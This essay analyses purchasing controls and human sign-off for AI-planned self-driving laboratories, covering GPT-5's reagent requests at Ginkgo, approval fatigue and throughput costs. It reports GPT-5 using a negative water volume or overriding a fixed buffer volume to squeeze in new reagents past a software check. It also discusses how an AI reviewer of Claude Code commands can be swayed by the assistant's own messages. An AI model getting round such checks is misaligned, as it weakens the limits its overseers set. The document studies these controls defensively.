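Spending limits are most useful against software that goes wrong quickly. Suppose a fault makes a planner order a $50 bottle every minute from Friday evening until someone notices 60 hours later, on Monday morning. With no limit, it places 3,600 orders worth $180,000. A cap of $5,000 a month stops it after 100 orders, in an hour and 40 minutes. Adding a cap of $500 a day limits it to ten orders a day, or $2,000 over the four calendar days.

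If a fault affects only one listed material, a shelf limit prevents more unwanted spending than the monthly cap. The cap is useful when a fault affects many materials. If 200 powders are listed and the shelf has room for one more $50 pack of each, the shelf limits would allow $10,000 of unwanted orders, and the monthly cap would reduce that to $5,000. The cap also covers items with no shelf limit, such as gloves and pipette tips.

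Materials are a large part of what experiments cost, so a tight spending limit means fewer experiments. It might also change which experiments the planner chooses, as the size of the measurement allowance seemed to do in Toronto. A sensible monthly limit is therefore what the laboratory expects to spend plus a modest margin. If the planner reaches it by the twentieth of the month, somebody should read the list of what it bought before raising the limit.

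## Human sign-off for new materials

A person has to decide whether a laboratory should stock a material it has never held, because budgets, caps and reorder rules can't settle that question. If the permitted list can grow during a campaign, the inventory bound is only as reliable as those decisions, which is why the fourth premise requires independent judgement. Confirming that somebody signed a form is much easier than confirming that they judged the material for themselves. In the closest real case, an AI planner asked for new reagents and got many of them, but the published account doesn't make clear whether anyone judged them independently.

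### GPT-5 asks for reagents

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six months of experiments that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed and robots carried out at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. OpenAI announced the results in February 2026. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work.

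The task was to make protein cheaply without living cells. The method mixes lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, with DNA that encodes the desired protein, then adds energy sources, salts and chemical building blocks. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it a recipe makes.

GPT-5 wrote its designs for plastic plates with 384 wells. Each plate tested four copies of each of 78 recipes, alongside standards and controls. Before the robots ran a plate, a program checked its layout, the volumes and whether the laboratory had every reagent in the design. Some designs failed the check, so the team had GPT-5 write twice as many as were needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the reagents and loaded them.

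The campaign had six rounds, numbered Step 0 to Step 5. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes, although their figures for the separate steps add up to 28,008. They also report larger totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, which presumably include plates outside the six steps. Scientific American gives two months for the 36,000 recipes, but that period matches only Steps 3 to 5.

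GPT-5 started with a list of reagents that people had given it. In Step 1, many of its laboratory notebook entries suggested reagents that weren't on the list. The researchers later asked GPT-5 to rank these suggestions, then obtained the commercially available ones and added them for Step 2 or Step 3. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additions in all, but the laboratory could not obtain most of the enzymes among them because they were not for sale.

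GPT-5 proposed and ranked new materials but could not approve or buy them, so the first premise held. The fourth is harder to assess. Smith and colleagues report only one criterion for adding a material, which was commercial availability. They mention no hazard review, named approver or proposal that staff rejected for another reason, either in the main text or in the headings of the supplement.

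The additions included glucose, potassium phosphate and catalase, a common enzyme. An experienced biochemist could quickly judge these safe, and perhaps one did and saw no reason to write it down. But commercial availability is a poor substitute for that review. It excluded harmless enzymes because no company stocked them, and it would have allowed any material on sale, regardless of hazard.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), mentions human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling. For biosecurity, it refers to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for assessing dangerous capabilities in its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the paper names no concrete measures. The framework could not replace sign-off anyway, because it doesn't determine whether a particular lab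 should stock a particular material.

GPT-5 also influenced the stock without requesting anything. Its early notebook entries described large differences in yield between copies of the same recipe, with variation above 40% on some plates. In response, staff diluted several stock solutions, made one more alkaline and replaced a starch-based ingredient with a shorter-chain version. The variation fell to a median of 17%. These changes were sensible, but under a strict specification the shorter-chain ingredient is a new material, and an approver who read only the ranked list would not have seen it.

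Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American that when GPT-5 received new reagents, it tried to use as many as possible and made room by setting a negative volume of water. The technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. Smith and colleagues describe what is probably the same plate, though in their version GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer. They then tightened the software check. The overfilled wells did no harm, but people who notice something odd don't necessarily stop the run, and new materials can expose gaps in a check written for the old list.

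### What the additions were worth

The best recipe made protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which came from Michael Jewett's laboratory. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. If the new reagents produced this gain, a laboratory that refused such requests would miss a large improvement.

The evidence can't establish that the materials GPT-5 prioritized caused the fall in costs. Potassium phosphate appears in all six of the best recipes, but catalase, adenosine, oxaloacetic acid and dilithium acetyl phosphate each appear in only one. Nicotinamide is also in all six, but it was not on GPT-5's priority list, so people must have stocked it for some other reason. In Step 2, GPT-5 used the additions sparingly and costs still fell.

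The big improvement came in Step 3, when GPT-5 made more use of the new materials. By then the team had also switched to a different DNA template, improved the lysate, and given GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis tools, fuller measurements and the preprint describing Jewett's record. Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was hard to know how much his published work had helped (Buntz 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*).

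Some of the credit belongs to GPT-5's suggestions. Before it saw the preprint, it proposed replacing expensive nucleotide building blocks with cheaper forms, a substitution also central to Jewett's recipe. The idea was sound, regardless of how much it affected the final price.

Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Jewett's recipe. The other reagents fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, which accounts for $34 of the total $276 saving, or about 12%. Even if the additions accounted for all of that, the other 88% came from using less lysate and DNA per litre and getting more protein from each litre. The additions may also have helped raise the yield. Rerunning Steps 3 to 5 with the original list would have separated the effects, but Smith and colleagues report no such comparison.

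### The case for asking a person

Le Cong, a Stanford scientist and co-founder of LabOS, argues in GEN that the self-driving laboratory is a bad idea if it means taking people out of the lead. He would let AI carry out experiments while scientists set the objectives and constraints, interpret the results and govern the risks. He also suggests adding a sentence to the AI system's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval."

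The AI system can be instructed to order only materials on a permitted list and to get human sign-off for anything else. But an instruction works only if the system follows it, so the laboratory's purchasing software should enforce the same rule.

Cong thinks the risk of AI causing physical harm is relatively low at present, partly because a rogue system would still need a human accomplice to make and release something dangerous. But a person can help such a system by accident, by signing a routine-looking request without reading it, and Cong also worries that people may trust AI too much.

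A person may also know something that neither the planner nor the list contains, such as that the ventilation is broken, that the neighbouring group works with something incompatible, or that the project's funder has ruled out a line of research. The AI shopkeeper's onion contract failed because the AI lacked this kind of knowledge.

Universities already require human approval for some chemical purchases. Generally, a safety office must approve purchases of radioactive material or controlled drugs, while a research group can buy most other chemicals with the budget holder's approval. The US workplace safety rule for laboratories also requires employers to specify which operations need prior approval.

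The usual approval procedures for new materials don't fit an AI planner well. They classify each material by the hazard it poses on its own, and they rely on a trained researcher who requests the material and is accountable for its use. An AI planner can't be accountable, so a named scientist has to adopt its request as their own for approval to mean what it does when a human colleague makes the request.

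### What the approver needs to see

A request should let the approver decide without having to reconstruct the experiment. Trehalose, a sugar on GPT-5's ranked list, makes a harmless example.

| The request gives | For trehalose | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The dry sugar, at a stated purity, with no substitutes | The approval covers more products than the approver had in mind |
| Amount | 30 g on the shelf and 60 g a year | One approval becomes an open-ended supply |
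| Purpose | Testing whether it raises protein yield, at 25 to 100 millimoles per litre | The approver can't tell whether the amount makes sense |
| Check against stock | Similar sugars already on the shelf, and anything it reacts with | The laboratory buys duplicates or creates a bad combination |
| Independent reason | A scientist's own account of why the test is worth doing | The approver judges the planner's argument instead of the material |

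A reviewer can check the amount requested against the stated purpose. A 20-microlitre reaction at the top concentration contains 0.68 milligrams of trehalose. Step 5, the largest step that GPT-5 designed after Step 0, used 128 plates with 312 test wells each, or 39,936 wells. If every well had contained trehalose at the top concentration, the robots would have used about 27 grams. A request for 30 grams fits that purpose, but a request for a kilogram would need an explanation.

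The identity of each material matters because one request can contain several. One entry on GPT-5's list covers trehalose, betaine, the polymer PEG-8000 and TMAO. An approver who agreed to "item 14" would have added four materials, each with its own concentration range and place in future recipes.

The independent reason is the hardest part to get, since the planner often has more information about its request than anyone else. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant that asks its user for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews the commands in the user's place. Anthropic hid the assistant's messages from the reviewer so that they couldn't lead it to a bad decision. When the reviewer could read those messages and the output of the assistant's tools, it did worse at stopping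 commands that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of the drop, and the test used only 52 real cases. A software reviewer may also be easier to persuade than a chemist. Another version of the reviewer saw only the commands. It missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A reviewer therefore needs to know what people want, and should get that information directly from them.

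A laboratory could arrange its form the same way. The approver would first see the material and the campaign's objective, as written by a scientist, and would write down a provisional answer. The form would show the planner's explanation only after that. The explanation is still worth reading, since GPT-5 was right about the cheaper nucleotides, but it is better evidence about whether an experiment might work than about whether the laboratory should hold the material.

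In most of its mistakes, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had already consented, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. Approvers can easily make the same mistake with materials. Agreement to a project doesn't cover every reagent the project might use, and last month's approval of a dilute solution doesn't cover the concentrated one. The approval should state its limits so that nobody has to infer them later.

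### Sixty requests, 4,170 pairs

An approver can judge every material correctly and still miss what the materials do together. Forty materials can form 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs, and 100 materials can form 4,950. A laboratory whose list grows from 40 to 100 materials therefore adds 4,170 pairs over 60 requests, or about 70 per request. Checking all the new pairs at one minute each would take almost 70 hours. The number of possible sets of three grows from 9,880 to 161,700, and GPT-5's recipes combined many more than three ingredients.

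Nearly all of these combinations are harmless or useless, so the totals measure how much there is to check, not how much danger there is. But a later purchase can make an earlier approval outdated. For example, one person may approve a material in January that is safe with everything on the shelf, and another may approve a second material in June that is safe on its own. If the two are dangerous together, only the June approver has a chance to notice, and only if the form requires them to look at the January material.

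Software can do much of this checking. Safety data sheets usually list what a chemical shouldn't touch, so a program could compare each request with everything on the permitted list and show the approver only the matches. That would catch known storage and mixing hazards, but it wouldn't show what the planner could make. To check that, a laboratory could run route-planning software of the kind Hassen and colleagues used, once with the new material and once without, and have a chemist review the difference. The software will miss some routes, so finding no difference is only mildly reassuring.

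Reviewing requests in batches also helps. Ginkgo's staff had GPT-5's suggestions in one ranked list, where a troublesome combination is much easier to spot than across 20 forms submitted on different days.

A stricter approach is to cap the length of the list. If a laboratory with 100 materials removes one each time it adds one, the number of pairs stays at 4,950. Each exchange still replaces 99 old pairs with 99 that nobody has considered, but someone has to decide which material the laboratory no longer needs. Whoever takes it off the list also has to remove the bottle from the shelf.

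### How often a bad request gets through

Suppose a planner makes three requests a year that a well-informed person would refuse, and the approver catches each with probability 0.8. The chance of catching all three is 0.8³, or 0.512, so at least one gets through in 49% of years. Over three years, with nine such requests, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%.

Both inputs are invented for illustration, because no laboratory has published either number. Other catch rates give these results:

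| Chance of catching each bad request | At least one gets through in a year | At least one in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 87% |
| 90% | 27% | 61% |
| 96% | 12% | 31% |
| 99% | 3% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, meaning that an approver who misses one bad request is no more likely to miss the next. Real mistakes tend to cluster. An approver who doesn't understand one class of chemical may approve every request for it. In the extreme case, where the approver catches either all of a year's bad requests or none of them, bad requests get through in only 20% of years, but in those years all three do. The average is 0.6 a year whether mistakes are independent or clustered.

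It also assumes that a refusal is final. If the planner can reword a refused request and resubmit it, and the approver judges it afresh, the chance that the approver refuses it both times is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. At least one bad request then gets through in 74% of years. A refusal should therefore apply to the material, and a second request for the same material should begin with the first refusal and the reason for it.

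Wrongly approving a material does more lasting damage than a mistake in most approval systems, because the approval covers more than one action. The material stays on the permitted list, the replenishment rule keeps buying it, and every later design can use it.

### When approval becomes a habit

The best measurements of how people respond to requests from AI come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the assistant's permission requests; the company's earlier figure was 93%. Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so high rates don't prove carelessness.

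A controlled study with 1,053 paid testers is more worrying. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to a laboratory. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer answers a prompt in seconds, while a purchase request can wait until somebody has time to think about it. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making an automatic reviewer the default. The decline over a session is more relevant, because an approver who has seen 50 harmless reagents in a row has much the same reason as the testers to stop reading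 the requests.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans the assistant shows them, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans people catch. Even so, people evidently treat a plan as something to decide about. A laboratory might get better decisions by presenting new materials a few times a year, together with the campaign they are for, than by sending a message about each bottle.

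The laboratory also has fewer decisions to review than a developer does. According to Anthropic, its prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, whereas GPT-5 made a little over 20 suggestions in a six-month campaign. At an hour each, careful reviews would have taken about three working days in total. Sign-off for new materials can stay rare as long as the laboratory keeps refills out of the same queue.

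Approving requests in advance because they are annoying is a bad way to reduce their number. Among Claude Code's users, 62% have bypassed permission checks or told the assistant to stop asking about a whole type of command. The equivalent in a laboratory is a standing approval for "buffers" or for anything under $50, which reduces the number of requests by giving the planner control over part of the permitted list.

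### Second reviewers, expiry dates and decoys

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same bad requests. If each catches 80% of bad requests independently, together they catch 96%, and the chance that a bad request gets through in a year drops from 49% with one reviewer to 12%. If the second reviewer catches only half of what the first misses, together they catch 90%, and the chance is 27%.

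Data from Anthropic's study can be used to check for this kind of independence between a person and a program. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. Human testers caught six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. The commands the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding human review raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

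A laboratory should choose a second reviewer who looks for different things. A chemist and a safety officer will probably overlap less in what they check than two chemists from the same group. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's decision, or each may assume that the other has read the request carefully. A program can first handle the checks that programs do well, such as comparing the request with the list, checking the arithmetic and flagging known incompatibilities. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

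Its automatic reviewer also hands control back to a person after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. A laboratory could similarly suspend its planner's requests after three consecutive refusals, so that a scientist asks what the planner is trying to do instead of judging a fourth variation on the same idea.

Expiry dates limit how long a mistake lasts. On average, 0.6 wrongly approved materials join the list each year, so without expiry dates there would be an average of three after five years. If every addition instead expires after a year and an approver reviews it again, with the same 80% chance of catching a mistake, the average levels off at 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. This assumes that each review is independent of the last. If approvers renew a material just because a colleague approved it last year, mistakes accumulate as before.

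Renewals add to the number of requests, which should stay small. Software can offset some of this by removing a material from the list, without human review, when no design has used it for a year. People then review only the materials the planner is using, and they can look at the experiments it ran rather than the ones it proposed.

A laboratory can estimate its own catch rate by copying the study's method and slipping in an occasional decoy, a request that the approver should refuse and that the purchasing software will never send to a supplier. A small sample gives only a rough estimate, since someone who catches only 74% of bad requests still has a 5% chance of catching ten decoys out of ten. Decoys also make bad requests less rare, which gives the approver a reason to keep reading requests carefully.

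## What the controls cost in throughput

Purchasing controls can hinder a laboratory's research in three ways. Some experiments never run because the laboratory lacks the materials, others produce results later, and people spend hours on approvals that they could have spent on research. When one reagent is late, robots can often run experiments that don't need it, so a delay isn't always lost work.

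No self-driving laboratory appears to have published a comparison of its output with and without purchase approvals. Most of the evidence therefore comes from calculations and from ordinary laboratories where supplies ran short.

### Experiments, days and hours

Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, define throughput as the rate at which a platform can conduct experiments, including preparing and measuring samples. They ask researchers to report both a theoretical rate and a demonstrated one. One of their own systems could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed, but managed about 100 an hour with the slower reactions it was studying. Reaction time reduced throughput by more than 90% from the theoretical rate, without any delivery delays.

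They also define operational lifetime, the total time a platform can keep conducting experiments, and distinguish running with human help from running without it. In one of their systems, an ingredient degraded within two days, so the unassisted lifetime was two days. When the laboratory prepared a fresh batch every two days, the platform could run continuously for up to a month, which was its assisted lifetime. AutoDNA's 162.9-hour run was assisted, because people refilled its reagents. The Toronto agent's 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message measured only how long it worked without instructions.

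How long the robots can run unassisted depends on what is loaded, not on who approved the purchase. If they use 20 mL of a reagent a day, 400 mL lasts 20 days. Faults may stop them much sooner, and faster purchasing won't fix those. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) simulated three faults in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*: a transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. People fixed these by steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse.

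A laboratory can also look faster than it is if it measures throughput selectively. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) asks for throughput reports to include the length of each batch, the number of devices working in parallel, and the cost of failures and retries. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds calendar time and human work to the list. Calendar time is essential for judging purchasing controls, because a laboratory that counts only the hours when its robots are running won't record a week spent waiting for a reagent.

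Throughput doesn't measure how quickly a laboratory reaches a wanted result, which also depends on how well the planner chooses. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, use the acceleration factor for this:

$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{AL}}}$$

$n_{\text{AL}}$ is the number of experiments the planner needs to reach a given result, and $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number a reference method needs, such as choosing at random. The median ratio of $n_{\text{ref}}$ to $n_{\text{AL}}$ in the reviewed studies was 6. A second measure, the enhancement factor, compares the best results of the two methods after the same number of experiments.

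The acceleration factor doesn't include waiting. Suppose a planner needs 10 experiments where random choice needs 60, and the robots run 10 a day. The planner finishes in one day instead of six. If both campaigns first wait seven days for a material, they take 8 and 13 days. The planner still needs a sixth as many experiments, but it finishes only 1.6 times as fast. The same delay reduces the speedup more in a laboratory that runs experiments faster.

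### A slower refill needs an earlier order

A three-day approval lengthens the lead time from four days to seven for the reagent that the robots use at 20 mL a day. The reorder point rises from about 100 mL to 140 + 1.645 × 6 × √7, or about 166 mL. The laboratory requests each refill about three days sooner, so the experiments continue during the approval.

The robots use 60 mL of the additional 66 mL while the request waits for approval, so the average amount left when a delivery arrives rises only from about 20 mL to 26 mL. At the earlier price of $125 a litre, the extra 6 mL costs less than a dollar.

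The shelf limit may need adjusting. At the time of the request, the shelf holds 166 mL, so a 400 mL order would exceed the 500 mL limit. Even if software checks the limit just before the purchase order goes out, when stock has fallen to about 106 mL, the order will still be about 6 mL too large. Ordering 370 mL at a time would leave room for a few days of slow use, and the laboratory would place about 20 orders a year instead of 18.

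This only works if somebody raises the reorder point to allow for the approval delay. If it stays at 100 mL, the stock lasts five days on average and the robots then wait two days for the delivery. All experiments that need the reagent therefore lose two days in every 22, or about 33 days a year.

Approval times also vary, which the basic formula ignores. A common extension adds the standard deviation of the lead time, $s$:

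$$\text{reorder point} = dL + z\sqrt{L\sigma^2 + d^2s^2}$$

If the lead time averages seven days with a standard deviation of two, the reorder point rises to about 211 mL, including 71 mL of reserve. An approval that always took five days would give a reorder point of about 210 mL, with only 30 mL of reserve. A laboratory may therefore gain more from making approvals predictable than from making them slightly faster on average.

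### When a reserve isn't enough

A reserve can't cover a wait that is longer than the material's shelf life. If a laboratory bought Volk and Abolhasani's ingredient, which lasts two days, and used 20 mL a day, it could never usefully hold more than 40 mL, far below the 166 mL that a seven-day lead time requires. Someone would have to approve a delivery schedule instead, such as 40 mL every two days for a month. That one approval would cover 15 deliveries and cap the total at 600 mL. A laboratory that makes the perishable material itself, as Volk and Abolhasani's did, may be able to keep a reserve of the ingredients for it.

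A purchasing delay can make an experiment impossible even when the reagent doesn't spoil. In February 2025, the US government put a $1 spending limit on most of its employees' payment cards. WIRED's *Federal Science Hamstrung by DOGE’s Credit Card Spending Limit* (2025) quotes a researcher at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) who couldn't get antibodies for vaccine tests in rodents. Such studies typically use animals 6 to 8 weeks old, and some of his grew too old while he waited, so the experiment couldn't run.

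Food and Drug Administration staff told WIRED that a tank of liquid nitrogen, which used to arrive the day they asked for it, now took about a week. These accounts come mostly from anonymous employees of human-run laboratories, and a near-total block on card purchases is much harsher than a sign-off rule, but the way people responded is still informative. NIH staff used mailing lists to ask other buildings for reagents, and an Environmental Protection Agency employee described divisions bartering for supplies. A laboratory that makes its approved route too slow can expect materials to arrive by other routes, which would make the argument's second premise false.

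Frequent review helps only if supplies last until the delivery arrives. During an earlier pause at NIH, in January 2025, a source told CNN that officials would review essential requests daily. One researcher there expected his study to run out of key supplies within about a week. Daily review adds little delay, but the supplier still needs time to deliver.

Erratic demand causes a different problem, because stock can run out before a refill arrives. Suppose the laboratory requests a refill when 166 mL remains, and the planner then doubles its use to 40 mL a day. The stock lasts about four days, and the robots sit idle for three more until the delivery arrives. *The impact of SLMTA in improving laboratory quality systems* describes a Caribbean medical laboratory that often ran out of supplies because its workload was unpredictable, deliveries were late and suppliers had items on back-order.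 Poor stock records made forecasting harder.

A self-driving laboratory can forecast its reagent use better than a hospital, which doesn't know how many patients will need a test next week. The laboratory could require the planner to commit to reagent use a week ahead. The planner would then have less freedom to act on new results, so this makes sense only for materials with long lead times.

The most detailed figures on supply come from *Inventory management performance for laboratory commodities and their challenges*, which covers 17 hospitals and health centres in Ethiopia's Gambella region in 2021. Resupply took at least 14 days and averaged 33.3 days. No facility received everything it ordered, and each placed an average of about seven emergency orders a year.

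Larger stocks don't automatically solve this. *Inventory management performance for laboratory commodities in public hospitals of Jimma zone* found that almost every item had run out for at least a day in the previous three months, with an average shortage of 8.5 days. While some materials ran out, others expired or spoiled, and the wastage rate over a year was about 27%, at a cost of roughly $10,250.

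The average length of shortages across a whole stock can hide a long shortage of one reagent that stops the work. *Assessment of laboratory logistics management information system practice* reports that in Addis Ababa in 2010, shortages averaged 6 days for reagents that count a type of immune cell and 40 days for those used in two liver tests.

Shortages seem to interrupt work, though it is hard to say how often. In Harar, also in Ethiopia, *Level of health laboratory service quality, service interruptions, and its predictors* found that the odds of an interruption were 6.8 times as high in laboratories without enough reagents. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 32.83, so the real effect could be slight or very large. Slow responses from senior managers had a similar association with interruptions and a similarly wide interval.

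Faster approval doesn't help when the supplier has nothing to sell. *Invisible and undervalued*, a study of laboratory workers in Sierra Leone, describes a laboratory that depended on one vendor and had received no reagents for several months. Staff also complained that reagents came for broken machines while heavily used ones received few or none. Approving alternative suppliers and products in advance would help a laboratory that depends on one vendor. The mismatch between the reagents delivered and the machines in use is a reason for purchasers to consult the people who use the materials.

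These health laboratories have much weaker supply chains than a well-funded laboratory in Boston or Shanghai, so their delivery times are not typical. But some materials arrive slowly at any laboratory, especially those made to order. *CustomKinFragLib* cites the chemical supplier Enamine's claim that it makes such molecules within three to four weeks, with a success rate above 80%. *The Pan-Canadian Chemical Library* gives about six weeks for made-to-order building blocks, the small molecules that chemists assemble into larger ones.

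A fixed approval time adds proportionally less to a long wait:

| Delivery | Time without approval | Increase from a three-day approval |
|---|---|---|
| The reagent in the worked example | 4 days | 75% |
| Made-to-order molecules, supplier's claim | 3 to 4 weeks | 11% to 14% |
| Health-laboratory supplies in Gambella | 33.3 days on average | 9% |
| Made-to-order building blocks | About 6 weeks | 7% |

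### Waiting for a new material

A laboratory has no stock of a material it has never held, so the approval delay postpones the experiments that need it by its full length. Suppose the robots run 40 experiments a day and the planner requests a new material for 80 experiments. If a person takes two days to approve the request and the supplier then takes five days to deliver the material, those 80 experiments wait seven days instead of five.

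| Period | Experiments run if other work is available | Experiments run if there is no other work |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–2, approval | 80 | 0 |
| Days 3–7, delivery | 200 | 0 |
| Days 8–9, using the new material | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 360 | 80 |

Without the approval step, the material would arrive at the end of day 5 and the planner would have its results by the end of day 7. Approval therefore delays the results by two days in both cases. If other work is available, the laboratory still completes 360 experiments in nine days, so its throughput doesn't change.

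If there is no other work, the robots stand idle for seven days, two for approval and five for the supplier. The laboratory could run 80 experiments in the two days taken by approval, but it loses that output only if it would have had experiments to run after day 7.

A throughput figure would make the first case look slightly better than it is, because it would count all experiments equally. The other experiments may be the planner's second choices, or less useful without the delayed results. At Ginkgo, the reagents that GPT-5 suggested in Step 1 went into use in Step 2 or Step 3, so the robots had other recipes to test before the later reagents arrived. A campaign that depends on a single missing ingredient has no other recipes to test.

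Delays also add up when each request depends on the result of the last. Three such requests would add six days of approval time, while three made together would add two. At the start of a campaign, a planner should therefore request all the materials it can foresee needing, even those it won't use for weeks.

Reviewing requests in batches makes dangerous combinations easier to spot, but it delays approval. If requests arrive evenly and a committee meets once a month, the average request waits about 15 days. With weekly meetings, the average wait is three and a half days. A laboratory could review most requests before each campaign and let a named person handle urgent ones, checking them against the earlier batch for dangerous combinations.

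### Thirty hours or a hundred

Suppose a laboratory considers 60 additions a year and spends 30 minutes on each, which takes 30 hours. If it also approves 1,200 refills a year (about 66 materials, each refilled 18 times) at five minutes each, those take another 100 hours.

These figures are illustrative, but refills would take up most of the time under most plausible assumptions because there are so many of them. Additions would take only 60 hours in total even if the laboratory spent a full hour on each one, or if a second reviewer also spent 30 minutes on each.

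People also add little by reviewing refills from a fixed list, because software can compare the product, quantity and yearly total with limits that people have already approved. If software passes 95% of refills, a person reviews the other 60, perhaps because a supplier has changed the product or a yearly cap is close. Reviewing refills then takes five hours a year instead of 100, and the laboratory's total approval time, including additions, falls from 130 hours a year to 35.

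The shorter queue may also improve approvers' decisions. Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after they had seen many requests, and an approver who clears 1,200 refills a year may also become less likely to refuse.

### Working from a fixed stock

If people never add to the list, the laboratory cannot run some experiments and takes longer over others. The best estimate of both effects comes from Hassen and colleagues, who compared a university's building blocks with a far larger commercial stock.

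The software found routes for around 60% of molecules with the small stock and 70% with the large one. The gap was about 12 percentage points in most test sets and 17 in a set of 1,000 representative molecules. So if a planner proposed 100 drug-like molecules, the small stock would rule out roughly 12 that the large one would allow. Another 30 or so would have no route from either stock, and buying more building blocks would not help with those. The software searched for up to 15 minutes per molecule and considered routes of up to eight steps, so a longer search might find more.

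Although routes from the small stock were two steps longer on average, Hassen and colleagues found no group of drug-like molecules for which routes were much longer or missing. This suggests that a well-chosen small stock slows work on all types of molecule without making any type impossible to synthesize.

The delay from two extra steps depends on how many molecules need them. Suppose each step takes one day of robot time and buying the missing building block takes seven days, including approval. Making one molecule from stock adds two days, which is quicker than waiting. If ten molecules need the same building block and the robots perform one step at a time, the longer routes add 20 days of robot time. The laboratory should then request the building block and run other work until it arrives.

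Longer routes also consume more material. If 80% of the material remains after each step, only 64% remains after two, so the laboratory has to start with about 56% more than it would if nothing were lost. A yearly cap that was high enough for short routes may be too low for longer ones.

A planner can reduce this loss of throughput by choosing molecules that can be made from the building blocks in stock. Hassen and colleagues trained a fast program to predict whether a given molecule could be made from the university's building blocks, then used it to guide a molecule generator. After further filtering, they had 20,055 candidates with complete routes from stock, of which 4,675 needed no more than five steps. Chemists made three in one or two steps each. One clearly inhibited the target enzyme, and the other two inhibited it weakly.

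The team also ran the generator with a predictor trained on the commercial stock, then checked which of its molecules the university could make. Only 1,124 of the makeable and promising molecules appeared in both sets. Designing first and checking the stock afterwards, as AutoDNA does, may therefore miss good options that a planner would find by considering the stock from the start. The team can retrain its predictor within a day when the stock changes, so occasional additions needn't delay planning.

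A larger starting list also reduces the throughput lost to purchasing controls, and it need not be expensive. *DIY Virtual Chemical Libraries* selected 1,000 building blocks, with an estimated total price of $8,576, that could in theory make about 14 million products. Beyond about 1,000 building blocks, each extra dollar added far fewer products. *SynCoGen* (2025) describes a set of 93 building blocks that could make more than a billion molecules using 19 types of reaction. The two counts aren't directly comparable because they use different reactions, and nobody has made most of these molecules.

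Such numbers are good for throughput, but a laboratory that wants fewer requests during a campaign has to do more of the reviewing beforehand. A list of 1,000 materials, for example, has 499,500 possible pairs to check.

### The case for automating restocking

Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues argue in *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation* (2025) that human involvement is the bottleneck. They use "care" to mean all the work people do to keep an automated laboratory running. Before an experiment, this includes turning a goal into instructions for machines and reserving equipment and reagents. During the work, it includes setting up, cleaning, restocking, watching for problems and handling errors.

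They argue that care limits a laboratory in two ways. People have to adapt and test each new procedure, which restricts the range of experiments, and they can look after only so many experiments at once, which restricts throughput. For example, a pipetting robot can add 2 mL of growth medium to every well of a plate, but a user first has to check when the robot is free, reserve it, prepare the tubes, put everything in place and write a matching program.

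The proposed solution is "self-maintainability", a laboratory's ability to keep itself working as it uses up materials, equipment wears out and unexpected events interrupt the work. Sensors and cameras would track the laboratory's contents. A central AI system would plan each experiment, reserve what the experiment needs and change the plan when conditions change. The user in the example would only need to ask for the medium to be added. People could still inspect a log of important decisions, and the system could ask them to confirm some.

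The argument is credible because people are slow at this work, and a run that stops on Friday night may stay stopped until Monday. But the paper is conceptual and presents no data or working system. Ochiai and colleagues don't estimate how much restocking reduces throughput compared with repairs, cleaning or programming. Three of them are inventors on patents or patent applications covering self-maintainability. They may still be right, but nobody can use their paper to calculate how much a purchasing control reduces throughput.

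They also don't separate restocking from deciding what to stock. In one part of their suggested design, robots ask a person for a refill, check what arrives and ask again if necessary. In another, the system estimates the consumables it needs and builds "additional ordering" into its plan if there aren't enough. They don't say whether the system could order materials the laboratory had never held, or whether anyone would approve the orders.

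Ochiai and colleagues object that automation makes users think about "things that are not important to them", such as where to store consumables. Automated restocking from a fixed list would meet most of their aim. Software could detect a shortage, check the order against the list and caps, and send it without waiting for a person. Robots could eventually unpack and load the delivery. But the people responsible for the laboratory have good reason to think about which materials an AI planner may use.

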